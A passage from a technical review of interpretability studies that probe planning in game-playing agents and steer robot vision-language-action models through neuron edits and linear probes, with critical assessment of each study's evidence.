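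Reading the plan from channels also let the researchers trace how the weights build it. Some weights activate the path channels on squares next to boxes and targets. Others copy each activation one square further along its direction, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the copying weights carry back along the path until it disappears. Where two routes compete, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. Multiplying the copying weights by 1.4 let the agent, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solve a 40 × 40 level. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different random starts.

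Whether this counts as planning depends on whether the agent evaluates plans by their consequences, the second part of Bush and colleagues' definition. The 2024 paper found no sign that the agent weighs several plans at once, though with low confidence. The 2025 paper found competing routes, but the agent doesn't seem to score them by length, even though each step reduces its reward. It tends to settle on the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. The agent also discards routes that hit obstacles, which is a crude form of evaluation.

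Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether a group of AI agents could rediscover the findings of the Sokoban study. The agents had the research question and a trained player, but no web access. On average they recovered 75.8% of 11 findings, although their underlying models may have seen the 2025 paper in training. They did better on probing than on interventions, and missed the bidirectional search.

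### Chess moves that the network finds and does not play

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine whose transformer network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers tested the network without the engine's usual search, on 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version doesn't. A probe identified the destination square of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. Accuracy was 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The researchers then replaced that square's activations with those from a slightly altered position. At layer 10, this reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations of the most damaging of 61 other squares reduced the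 log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, but the effects varied greatly with the type of position. Probes could also read the opponent's replies, although activation patching gave no clear evidence that the network uses them.

A plan can also influence a network's output without the network following it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) switched off Leela's later layers and recorded the move that the earlier ones favoured. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move, often a sacrifice, but the full network played a quieter one. On 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, a probe could read the winning side's next-but-one move with up to 79% accuracy, and interfering with that information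 lowered the probability of the right first move. In 97.0% of them, the network's estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the right move than after the move it chose.

The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They steered the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set, the steered network solved 519 more puzzles and lost 129. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering must do more than uncover solutions the network had already found.

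The labels for the Sokoban probes are what the agent went on to do, so an accurate probe necessarily predicts the agent's behaviour. But the labels for the chess probes are the correct moves, so an accurate probe can decode a plan that the network then abandons.

### Sparse features for a hidden rule

In all these studies, the researchers had to guess the concept before they could probe for it, which is not necessary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained SAEs on pairs of positions from good and bad lines of play. He found features that seemed to represent a threat from a rook or the safety of a piece. A probe on the features barely told good lines from bad, with an F1 score of 0.578, and he did not test whether the features affect the choice of move.

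*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR). The player sorts nine coloured shapes into four buckets, and a hidden rule, known to the experimenter, accepts or rejects each move. The paper uses two rules. Under the first, circles, stars, squares and triangles belong in buckets 0, 1, 2 and 3. Under the second, they belong in 1, 3, 0 and 2. No move satisfies both rules, so the result of any move that satisfies one of them identifies the rule in use. The agent is a small transformer whose weights are fixed during the test, and it sees only the board and the results of its recent moves. It often starts with the second rule's buckets and changes to the first rule's after a rejection.

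The researchers trained an SAE on activations from the points where the agent chooses an object's coordinates and a bucket. Its loss, for an activation x with feature values z and reconstruction x̂, is

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. In the third, ℓ is the list of scores (logits) that the agent gives to its possible actions, G is a linear map that predicts them from the features, and α is 0.1. Tan and colleagues added this term so that the features would keep information that matters for behaviour. Reconstruction error alone favours large components, whether or not they affect the action. Suppose a component of size 0.3 decides between two buckets with scores of 2 and −2. Dropping it adds only 0.09 to the reconstruction error, but if the predicted scores both become 0, the third term adds 0.1 × (4 + 4) = 0.8.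 Work on robot models weights reconstruction by its effect on actions for a similar reason.

The third term also makes the results harder to interpret. It trains the features to predict the action, so it's unsurprising that some of them correspond to the chosen bucket. Tan and colleagues report no run without the term and no plain probe for comparison.

For each concept, they grouped all features that were right about it at least 80% of the time when active. At least one feature in the group was active on 100% of the relevant decisions for the four buckets and 78.5% for the four shapes. But when any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51.3% of the time. The corresponding figure for shapes was 72.2%. A group can be much less precise than its members when they are wrong on different decisions. If four features are each active on the same eight correct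 decisions and on two wrong ones of their own, each is 80% precise, but the group is right on only 8 of 16 decisions.

Some single features were more specific. One was active when the agent opened an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, which succeeded about half the time, as expected of a first guess between two rules. Another was active when the agent put squares in bucket 2, which was consistently correct. These features fit a strategy of guessing and then switching, but they could equally represent only the agent's next move. None of the eight concepts with reported scores is the rule itself.

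Tan and colleagues did not remove or steer any of the features, so their evidence is correlational, like a probe score. A causal test would be easy to run in this game. If the feature for circles in bucket 1 contributes to the agent's opening guess, removing it on the first move should make the agent start with the other rule's buckets more often.

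## Changing a robot arm's speed and height through single neurons

Concepts may be easier to find in a vision-language-action (VLA) model than in a game agent, because its backbone learned language before its robot training and some of its neurons may still correspond to words. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, the first published attempt to steer VLAs through their activations. They searched for neurons associated with words such as "slow" and "up", held them at a constant value while the policy ran, and measured how the arm's movement changed. They chose neurons over sparse autoencoders because an autoencoder needs many activations to train on. Robot datasets are small and may not cover everything the model learned before its robot training.

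### Naming a neuron by the words it promotes

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward part computes one activation per neuron and uses it to weight a fixed vector:

FFN(x) = f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + … + fₘ(x)·wₘ

The activation fᵢ(x) depends on the input x, but the vector wᵢ, called a value vector, is fixed after training. OpenVLA has about 352,000 value vectors. The network adds the weighted sum to its residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, the network multiplies this stream by an output matrix with one row per token to get a score for each token.

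A value vector has the same length as the residual stream, so a researcher can multiply it by the output matrix to see which tokens score highest. Geva and colleagues used this method on language models in 2022. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the output matrix has three rows, (1, 0) for "slow", (−1, 0) for "fast" and (0, 1) for "cup". The value vector (2, 0.5) then scores 2, −2 and 0.5. A softmax turns these scores into 81%, 1% and 18%, so the neuron is labeled "slow".

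The name describes what the neuron pushes the output towards when its activation is positive, not the inputs that activate it. In the models that Häon and colleagues studied, activations can also be negative, and a "slow" neuron then pushes away from "slow". The projection also skips every layer between the neuron and the output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, warns that the projection may be less accurate for feed-forward components than for the residual stream.

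One neuron has little influence, so Häon and colleagues edited clusters of neurons with similar names. They picked the neurons by hand for some experiments. For others, they represented each neuron by the average embedding of its top five tokens, grouped it with its nearest neighbours, and took the group closest to the target word. In the "up" cluster for OpenVLA, most neurons had top tokens such as "up", "Up" and "UP". One had "Down" in fifth place. Another had the action token for a movement of 0.428 in second place, so a word and a movement shared one value vector.

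The edit replaces the activation of every neuron in the cluster S with a constant α and leaves the others alone. This changes the layer's output by

Δ = Σ (α − fᵢ(x))·wᵢ, summed over the neurons in S

If the "slow" neuron above has a natural activation of 0.5, it contributes (1, 0.25). Fixed at 10, it contributes (20, 5). Adding a steering vector would shift the stream by the same amount each time, but the shift from fixing a neuron depends on its natural activation. If the natural activation were 12, fixing the neuron at 10 would slightly weaken the policy's push towards "slow".

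### What robot training leaves of the words

Robot training rewards a VLA like OpenVLA only for the right action tokens, so it isn't obvious that neurons for words would survive it. To check, Häon and colleagues compared a π0 model with PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built on. They drew ten value vectors at random from each layer of both models, and counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens followed a common pattern. Both models had meaningful vectors at similar rates. In PaliGemma, one vector promoted "mouse" and "keyboard", and another promoted the names of stock-photo websites. In π0, one promoted "tough" and "strength", and another promoted Spanish given names. Some patterns were superficial, such as variable names from computer code.

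This is weaker evidence than it looks. Four tokens out of 30 is a lenient threshold, and a neuron can survive training because it no longer matters. For example, training may barely change the weights of a neuron for Spanish names if the neuron has no effect on the robot's actions.

Action tokens made up at least a few percent of the top 100 tokens in every layer of both OpenVLA and π0, with the largest share at the end. Häon and colleagues infer that the models start computing actions in the earliest layers, with no clean switch from processing the task to controlling the arm.

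They also compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on DROID. Almost all the most significant changes were in action tokens, with the fine-tuned model favouring some of them much more than others. Common words from the DROID instructions appeared among the top tokens about 1.2 times as often as before, so fine-tuning seems to have changed the words little.

### Fast and slow clusters in simulation

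Häon and colleagues then ran OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, with ten rollouts per task for each setting. They used hand-picked clusters of 10 or 20 "fast" or "slow" neurons and constants from 2 to 20. On average, the arm's displacement was 27.73% larger with the fast cluster than with the slow one, and the largest gap was 148.54%.

These figures compare the two edits with each other, so they don't show whether the fast cluster sped the arm up or the slow cluster slowed it down. The effect also varied a lot between settings. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the effect sizes, measured in units of the data's spread, ranged from −0.09 to 1.42. An effect of −0.09 is close to zero and would normally need more than 1,000 pairs of measurements to be that significant. Each setting had only 100 rollouts, so the pairs were probably individual time steps.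 Time steps are not independent, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty.

Häon and colleagues tested where in the network the edit works by building "up" clusters from the first half of the layers, the second half, or all of them. The arm's average displacement along the Y axis was 0.007 for early neurons, 0.086 for late ones and 0.098 for the full set. With strong edits and large clusters, the late neurons could match the full set. The researchers interpret this as a sign that concepts of motion are concentrated in the later layers. But the naming method could produce the same pattern, because it skips more layers for early neurons. Their names should therefore be less reliable, and an early neuron named "up" may not represent "up" in the rest of the network.

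### Low and slow on a real arm

The team tested π0-FAST on a physical UR5 arm. The model's training data did not include their setup, so they first fine-tuned it on demonstrations of two tasks. In one, the arm puts a toy penguin in a basket, with 75 demonstrations split evenly between low, medium and high paths. In the other, it puts a toy seal on a plate, with 120 demonstrations split between slow, medium and fast movements. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so if a "low" neuron lowered the path, the model could not have learned the link between the word and the movement from labels in these demonstrations. But the demonstrations did include low and slow movements, so the tests measure whether an edit can select a demonstrated style, which is easier than producing a new one.

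For each edit, Häon and colleagues chose the six value vectors with the most keywords among their top ten tokens and fixed the corresponding neurons' activations at 10. Two of the six "low" neurons also promoted "high", and three of the six "slow" neurons were actually "safe" neurons, because the keywords for slow movement included "safe". The team compared the edits with making no edit, fixing six random neurons at 10, and adding words to the prompt.

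Over ten rollouts of each variant, the "low" edit gave the lowest paths and the "slow" edit gave the smallest movements per step. The "high" and "fast" edits gave results similar to the unedited baseline, so only one edit in each pair worked. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy may already treat its normal path as high and fast. Comparing the unedited paths with the low, medium and high demonstrations would be a simple way to check this.

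Editing the random neurons made little difference, which suggests that the "low" and "slow" results were not just the effect of disturbing the network. However, the team used the same six random neurons throughout, so this control is a single random sample. Changing the prompt had a weaker effect than editing the neurons, but the prompts were awkward ("low place penguin in basket"). The same instruction was also paired with all three heights during fine-tuning, so the training data gave no signal that an extra word should change the path.

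The speed test is also weaker than the height test, in which the robot carried out the steered actions. In the speed test, the team computed actions for every variant from the same observations but executed only the unedited ones, then compared the distances between successive predicted positions. Using identical observations makes the comparison fair, but because the test is open-loop, it doesn't show whether the arm would have finished the task at the slower speed. On the project's web page, Häon and colleagues describe the robot completing the task faster with the "fast" neurons on, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that "fast" resembled the baseline.

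### What the edit costs in task success

Häon and colleagues give no success rates under steering. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured them in the broadest test of the method so far. They applied the constant edit to OpenVLA on four LIBERO suites, aiming to make the arm move higher or faster. The results for speed were:

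| Suite | Speed (cm/s), no edit | Speed, α = 10 | Speed, α = 20 | Success (%), no edit | Success, α = 10 | Success, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 11.3 | 11.1 | 12.7 | 58.0 | 44.0 | 1.5 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 14.0 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 77.5 | 59.0 | 2.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | 14.2 | 15.2 | 10.2 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 2.5 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 17.5 | 17.0 | 11.9 | 78.0 | 65.5 | 1.0 |

With the constant set to 10, the value Häon and colleagues used on the real arm, the robot succeeded less often in every suite and moved faster in only one. At 20, it almost always failed, and in two suites it was slower than with no edit. These results cast some doubt on the displacement figures from the earlier simulation, which included constants up to 20, because an arm that misses its target and keeps moving can cover a lot of distance.

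Changing the arm's height worked no better. At 20, average success fell from 71.37% to 27.37%, while the arm's mean height fell slightly in all four suites. At 5 and 10, success held up on average, but mean height never rose by more than 0.5 cm. Babu and colleagues note that the mean is a blunt measure, because the arm has to come down to grasp things whatever the edit. But the 95th percentile of height, which ignores those phases, never rose by more than 0.7 cm. Their third measure, which adds up the height above a threshold, rose in two suites at 20 and fell in the other two.

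In another simulator, on pick-and-place tasks based on the BridgeData V2 dataset, the edit did increase speed as intended. Fixing the neurons at 20 raised the average from 16.9 to 25.2 cm/s, but success dropped from 40% to 14.9%. Babu and colleagues attribute the losses to the constant value, which pushes the arm equally hard whether it is travelling or needs to be low or careful. In one example, the edited arm is supposed to put a mug in a microwave but lifts the mug so high that it hits the top of the microwave. The researchers address this with a feedback controller that adjusts the value as the arm moves.

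### Two attempts at replication

A student project at the University of California, Berkeley, failed in a similar way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models in Simulation*, Roychowdhury, Pagdanganan and colleagues sorted the value vectors in layer 13 of OpenVLA into ten clusters and steered with the cluster whose top tokens were "fast" and "quick". The steered policy succeeded in 1 of 108 rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial. In the clip they describe, the gripper sped up, overshot the plate and kept bumping into the bowl.

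The students judged the effects "negative or inconsistent". Their only comparison was three unsteered rollouts, all successful, but Babu and colleagues' 78% success rate on the same suite makes it clear that the edit harmed performance. It is less clear that the students reproduced the original method faithfully. A layer of OpenVLA has about 11,000 neurons, so ten clusters average around 1,000 each, and the students may have fixed far more neurons than the 10 or 20 in the original clusters.

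In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran a closer replication on a real robot, but tested colour instead of speed or height. They fine-tuned π0.5 to move one arm of a Mobile ALOHA robot towards either red or yellow chips. They then chose six neurons per colour by looking for words like "crimson" and "amber" among their top tokens, and fixed their activations at 10, as Häon and colleagues had. The instruction, "Approach the chips", didn't specify a colour. Over ten rollouts per condition, they measured how much closer the arm came to one colour than to the other.

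The steered results varied widely and overlapped with those for random neurons. Naming the colour in the prompt worked better than steering, the reverse of what Häon and colleagues found. The difference probably comes from the fine-tuning, because Jin and colleagues trained their policy on prompts that named the colour, while Häon and colleagues' training prompts never mentioned height or speed. Colour is also harder to steer this way. "Slow" applies to the whole movement, but "red" applies to a particular place on the table, and fixing the same neurons at the same value everywhere gives no information about where the red chips are.

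### Why the names need a language backbone

OpenVLA and π0-FAST produce action tokens through the same output matrix that scores words, so a value vector can raise the scores of "slow" and of certain action tokens at once. In π0.5, the actions come from the action expert. According to Jin and colleagues, the expert's activations have 1,024 numbers and the backbone's have 2,048. The expert's value vectors are therefore too short to multiply by the word matrix. Only the backbone's neurons can be named by the words their value vectors promote, and edits to them can affect the expert only indirectly.

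It does so through attention, with each layer of the expert reading what the backbone computed at the corresponding layer. Jin and colleagues explain that a later edit in the backbone therefore reaches fewer layers of the expert, and that nothing reads the final output of the backbone's last layer. The late neurons, which had the strongest effect in OpenVLA, thus have the least opportunity to affect anything in π0.5. That may be another reason why the colour edits did so little.

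Neurons can stay linked to direction words after a model's output changes. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, studied DualVLN, a policy that steers a mobile robot by written directions and generates its movements with a diffusion model. Neurons whose top tokens included "forward", "left" or "right" were about as common in DualVLN as in the vision-language model it was built on. When the researchers turned up the "left" neurons and turned down the "right" ones, left moves rose by 7.8% and right moves fell by 3.0%. Turning up "forward" and turning down "turn" raised forward moves by 3.2% and cut left moves by 19.3%, but cut right moves by only 0.8%. These results are suggestive at best, because they come from five episodes and were not compared with the effects of changing random neurons.

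Other policies, such as ACT, which Grant and colleagues use as a comparison, take no language input, so researchers cannot start from words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists the single output matrix among several properties of language models that many VLAs lack, and warns that tools relying on these properties still produce plausible numbers when the numbers no longer mean anything. For policies without language input, and for the action experts of VLAs like π0.5, researchers can instead fit a probe to a quantity they can measure, such as the height of the gripper.

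## Linear probes used to measure and control robot motion

Robotics researchers have plenty of measured values to fit probes to, because a simulator records the position of every object and a real arm records its own movements. Researchers first used probes to check what OpenVLA's activations contain, and later to change how an arm moves.

### Object states and scene changes in OpenVLA

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, recorded OpenVLA's activations during five successful rollouts of each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks. At the input embeddings and at each of the 32 layers after them, they trained one probe to predict facts about objects, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and another to predict facts about the action, such as whether the gripper is holding the bowl. Accuracy was above 90% at most layers and clearly lower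 only at the input embeddings. The researchers had expected object facts to appear in earlier layers than action facts, but they found no such pattern.

The ten tasks make this an easy test. Apart from two black bowls, every object starts in the same place, and the robot always puts a bowl on the plate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracies and hidden differences between layers. They dropped facts that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but didn't balance true and false frames for the rest. They also don't report a baseline score for always choosing the more common answer.

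They also connected the probes to DIARC, a program that reasons with explicit facts. DIARC could flag a contradiction, such as a bowl being both on the plate and in the drawer, but the error might be in the probe rather than the policy.

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) trained probes on OpenVLA's activations to predict how the camera image would change. They summarised each image as the average e of its patch embeddings, and the probes predicted the change over the next K steps, e(t+K) − e(t). Predicting the future image itself would be too easy, because successive frames are nearly identical. Across the four LIBERO suites, R² was between 0.09 and 0.18 for the next step and between 0.52 and 0.67 for 30 steps ahead. Probes on activations predicted the change better than probes on the embeddings in every suite and at every horizon. Nonlinear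 probes were never significantly better than linear ones, though 400 episodes may be too few to train them well.

Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an implicit world model, meaning some knowledge of how its surroundings change from one state to the next. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because each recorded scene is followed by only one course of action. A probe could therefore predict the change from the movement the policy is about to make, without any information about what a different movement would do. A stronger test would try several actions from the same state.

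### The smallest edit that changes a reading

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) uses a probe both to measure a feature and to change it. The paper borrows the terms "observable" and "controllable" from control engineering. A feature is observable at a layer if a single function recovers its value from the activations for every input. It is controllable if a single editing rule brings it into a target range for every input. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, so the paper reports how accurately the probe reads the feature and how often the edits succeed.

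Their observer is an ordinary linear probe on x, the average of a layer's activations over all token positions:

f(x) = Wᵀx + b

Their controller adds the shortest vector u that brings the reading into the range. If the reading is outside it, the solution is

u = (c − f(x)) · W / ‖W‖²

where c is the nearer end of the range. If the reading is already in range, u is zero.

Suppose a probe has weights W = (3, 4) and bias b = 0, and the activation is x = (1, 1). The probe's reading is 7. To raise it to 12, the controller adds u = 5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.6, 0.8), an edit of length 1. The new activation is (1.6, 1.8), and the reading is 4.8 + 7.2 = 12. Changing only the first number would take an edit of length 1.67, because part of that change would be perpendicular to W and would not affect the reading.

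Taufeeque and colleagues edited their Sokoban agent with nearly the same formula, but with only a lower limit. In a VLA, the controller also has to spread the edit over many token positions. It adds u to each position, which is the smallest edit, measured by total squared length, that shifts their average by u. For example, to shift the average of two positions by 1, adding 1 to both gives a total squared length of 2, while adding 2 to just one gives 4.

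A fixed steering vector shifts the probe's reading by the same amount for every activation. If the target range is 12 to 13 and the probe reads 7 on one activation and 10 on another, adding (0.6, 0.8) to both raises the readings to 12 and 15, so the second overshoots. The controller raises the first reading by 5 and the second by 2, which brings both to 12. However, it guarantees only the probe's reading, and the arm may still do something else.

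### Readings from four policies

Buurmeijer and colleagues trained observers on π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 with data from LIBERO and DROID, and on OpenVLA with BridgeData V2, another set of real robot demonstrations. For π0 and π0.5 they used only the backbone, not the action expert. R² was between 0.81 and 1.00 for the gripper's position and between 0.53 and 0.99 for its orientation, but much lower for the movements the robot was about to make. Each score is the best across the layers they probed, which inflates the results slightly.

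The high probe scores for position are not very surprising, because some of these models receive the robot's measured position as an input and their activations may just retain it. OpenVLA receives one image and no position measurements, so its probe scores are better evidence that a policy infers the arm's position from the camera image.

The linear probes' R² for movements fell by roughly a third from LIBERO to DROID, while their R² for position barely changed. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that LIBERO policies learn a fairly rigid mapping from state to action. Human demonstrations on real robots are also noisier, which lowers R² even if the network represents movements just as linearly.

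In an earlier abstract for the same paper, Buurmeijer and colleagues described OpenVLA's action features as "poorly linearly separable" and contrasted them with those of π0.5. They dropped this claim in the newer version, where they found a larger gap between simulated and real data than between architectures. The original contrast was also hard to interpret because the two models differ in inputs and evaluation data as well as architecture.

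The researchers then tested whether the probe directions affect the output by adding αW at one layer of π0 or π0-FAST and measuring the average change in the corresponding movement over 50 LIBERO episodes. In both models, stronger edits generally produced larger changes in all six continuous dimensions of movement. The gripper responded less regularly. Edits in later layers had less effect, perhaps because activations there are larger, so a vector of fixed size is a smaller share of them.

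### Steering π0.5 in simulation and on a real arm

For the closed-loop tests, Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the observers to properties of the whole rollout, such as how high the arm lifts an object or which object it picks up. The activations can't contain such a property before the policy has determined it, and an edit can't undo a grasp the robot has already made.

Tests in LIBERO-Spatial required the arm to lift the bowl either at most 10 cm or at least 20 cm while carrying it. Over 100 rollouts per method, the controller met these limits much more often than the unedited policy and kept task success high. Changing the prompt had little effect. Rejection sampling draws several action chunks and executes one that satisfies the limit, but even with 100 candidates it met the limit in under 10% of rollouts. It also increased computing time by 583%, compared with about 1% for the controller.

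Clipping the commanded movements also worked well, although the 20 cm minimum needed a safety margin of 4 cm. Height is easy to compute from the commands, so limiting it doesn't require editing activations, which is more useful for features that are hard to express as a limit on movement. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers wanted, in percent. The value-vector column shows results for the method that Häon and colleagues used to change speed and height.

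| Wanted behaviour | No edit | Prompt | Value vectors | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp a coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Choose a banana over a metal fork for the blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Choose a glass bowl over a plastic one for the oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The simulated test had 100 rollouts per method and the tests on the real arm had 50. The controller did best on every task, and no other method was consistently second. In the last two tests, the researchers checked only whether the robot picked up the object it chose, not whether it finished the task.

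All four wanted behaviours already occurred without any edit, so the controller only made existing behaviours more common. The observers also learned from few examples, such as seven handle grasps for the mug (14% of 50 unedited rollouts). An observer for "banana" may therefore encode where the banana lay, or which way the arm was already heading, much as the cheese vector in the maze network encoded one location. Moving the objects, or replacing the banana with another food, would help show what the observer encodes.

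### A quantity of interest and the next action

The linear representation hypothesis for language models usually concerns properties that stay fixed while the model computes, such as the language of a sentence. A robot's actions, however, change the quantities that a probe measures. To allow for this, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, restate the hypothesis starting from a quantity of interest ψ(s), which is any number that depends on the physical state s, such as the height of a mug or the distance from the gripper to a plate. This definition doesn't need words or tokens.

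An ordinary probe estimates ψ(s), the present value. Jeong and colleagues want the value after the robot has carried out an action chunk A. If F(s, A) is the state at the end of the chunk and h(s) is the activation before it, their version of the hypothesis is

ψ(F(s, A)) = h(s) · γ(A)

The reading is still linear in the activation, but the weights γ(A) depend on the chunk. One quantity no longer has one fixed direction.

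Their simplest example is a small vehicle that drives and turns. Its final sideways position is y + θD + T, where y is its current sideways position, θ is its heading, D is the distance it drives, and T is the sideways movement caused by turning during the chunk. This is the dot product of the state vector (y, θ, 1) and the action vector (1, D, T). With y = 0.2 m, θ = 0.1 radians, D = 1 m and T = 0.1 m, the vehicle ends at 0.4 m. D and T belong to the chunk's signature, a standard list of integrals that summarise a path. T depends on the order of the movements, because turning before driving moves the vehicle sideways and turning afterwards does not.

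Jeong and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of quantities and any error tolerance, there is a finite list of state-dependent numbers h(s) from which such readings work for every allowed chunk. They build the list from the derivatives of each quantity along the motions that the controls allow. For seven controls and signature terms up to second order, this takes 73 numbers per quantity. The proof assumes that the horizon is short, that the controls are bounded and enter the equations of motion linearly, and that these equations are real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness. Contact breaks the smoothness assumption, because a stationary mug starts to move abruptly when the gripper hits it. More importantly, the proof doesn't show that training a VLA produces a suitable representation, only that one exists.

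A second theorem, on steering, assumes that the reading above is exact and that the policy chooses chunks as a softmax layer does, with the log-probability of a chunk linear in the activation. Adding α times the right vector then multiplies each chunk's probability by exp(αψ), up to a common factor, so the expected value of ψ can't fall as α grows. For example, if two equally likely chunks end with the mug at heights of 0.1 m and 0.3 m, steering with α = 5 raises the second chunk's probability from 50% to 73% and the expected height from 0.20 m to 0.25 m.

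The rate of increase equals the variance of ψ over the policy's possible action chunks. This kind of steering changes the relative odds of actions the policy might take anyway, and it has no effect if those actions all lead to the same outcome. Jeong and colleagues describe the softmax-like form as an abstraction, not a description of existing VLAs.

### Why an accurate probe can steer the wrong way

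They tested the hypothesis on OpenVLA-OFT, using one LIBERO-Long task in which the robot puts two mugs on two plates. At each of 404 moments, they ran 32 different action chunks, one from the policy and 31 variations on it, restoring the simulator to the same state before each one. The earlier work on state changes did not make this comparison. The probe predicted how far a chunk would move each mug along each axis with an R² between 0.90 and 0.98. A simpler probe that predicts the same effect for a given chunk in every state scored between 0.80 and 0.95. Nonlinear readouts improved on the main probe by at most about 0.03.

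An ordinary probe of the two mugs' present heights scored 0.64 and 0.62 at predicting their heights after the chunk. Adding the effect of the chunk raised the scores to 0.95 and 0.96. The activations therefore contain information about what different actions would do, at least in this one task.

The researchers next used the probe to steer. They used the chain rule to calculate a steering direction from two derivatives. The probe gave how the quantity changes with the chunk, and the action head, OpenVLA-OFT's small output network, gave how the chunk changes with the activations. They compared this method with using the same probe without the head, using an ordinary probe of the present value, and using random directions. The table shows the median effect over 20 states, in millimetres, of changing the edit from strongly negative to strongly positive. A positive number means the quantity moved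 the intended way.

| Quantity to increase | Probe and action head | Probe without the head | Probe of present value | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper height | 9.8 | 0.4 | −4.2 | 0.6 |
| White mug height | 12.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Yellow mug height | 11.2 | 5.5 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| White mug's closeness to its plate | 11.9 | 7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Yellow mug's closeness to its plate | 12.2 | 9.2 | 3.5 | −0.2 |
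| Gripper's closeness to white mug | 8.9 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Gripper's closeness to yellow mug | 9.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | −0.4 |

The combined direction did about as well as one computed from the simulator. The ordinary probe, the kind most VLA studies train, moved four of the seven quantities the wrong way.

Adding an accurate probe's direction to an activation can move a robot the wrong way. Suppose an activation (z, c) contains the arm's height z and one other number c, and the action head commands an upward movement of c − 0.5z because the demonstrators raised the arm when it was low. A probe with the direction (1, 0) reads the height exactly. Adding this direction to the activation makes the head respond as if the arm were already higher, so it commands less upward movement and the arm ends up lower than it would have without the edit.

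The work of Buurmeijer and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem because their observers predict movements or the outcome of a rollout, not the present state. Their edits also have to pass through the rest of the network, whereas Jeong and colleagues edit the activations immediately before the action head, which is not very different from changing the action directly.

In closed loop, Jeong and colleagues recomputed the direction each time the policy planned a new chunk. After 2.4 seconds of one held-out episode, the gripper was 11.8 cm from the white mug without steering, 9 cm away when steered towards it, and 20 cm away when steered away from it. Steering towards the yellow-and-white mug brought the gripper less than 3 cm closer to it, and the policy still headed for the white one. They don't report success rates under steering.

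### Linear output layers and action heads

The steering theorem depends on a softmax-like output. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), Saurez, Lee and Har also start from the output layer, and argue that linear methods work on language models because the architecture requires it. A language model computes each token's score as a dot product w · h between a fixed vector w and the final activation h. If a token has the same score in two passages, the difference between their activations must be perpendicular to w. With w = (1, 0), for example, the activations (2, 5) and (2, −1) both give a score of 2. The part of the activation that determines the score therefore lies along w in every passage. Attention layers also copy information between positions through fixed linear maps, so the argument applies inside the network too.

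The formal theorem is less informative than it sounds, because it covers only features that a fixed linear map can recover, and such features lie in a fixed subspace almost by definition. The substantive claim is that linear layers push a network to represent its features this way. Saurez and colleagues tested this by replacing the linear output layer with a nonlinear network in a small transformer trained to divide numbers modulo 97. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some random starting weights, the transformer did arrange the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded, so linear structure can form with a nonlinear output but is not required.

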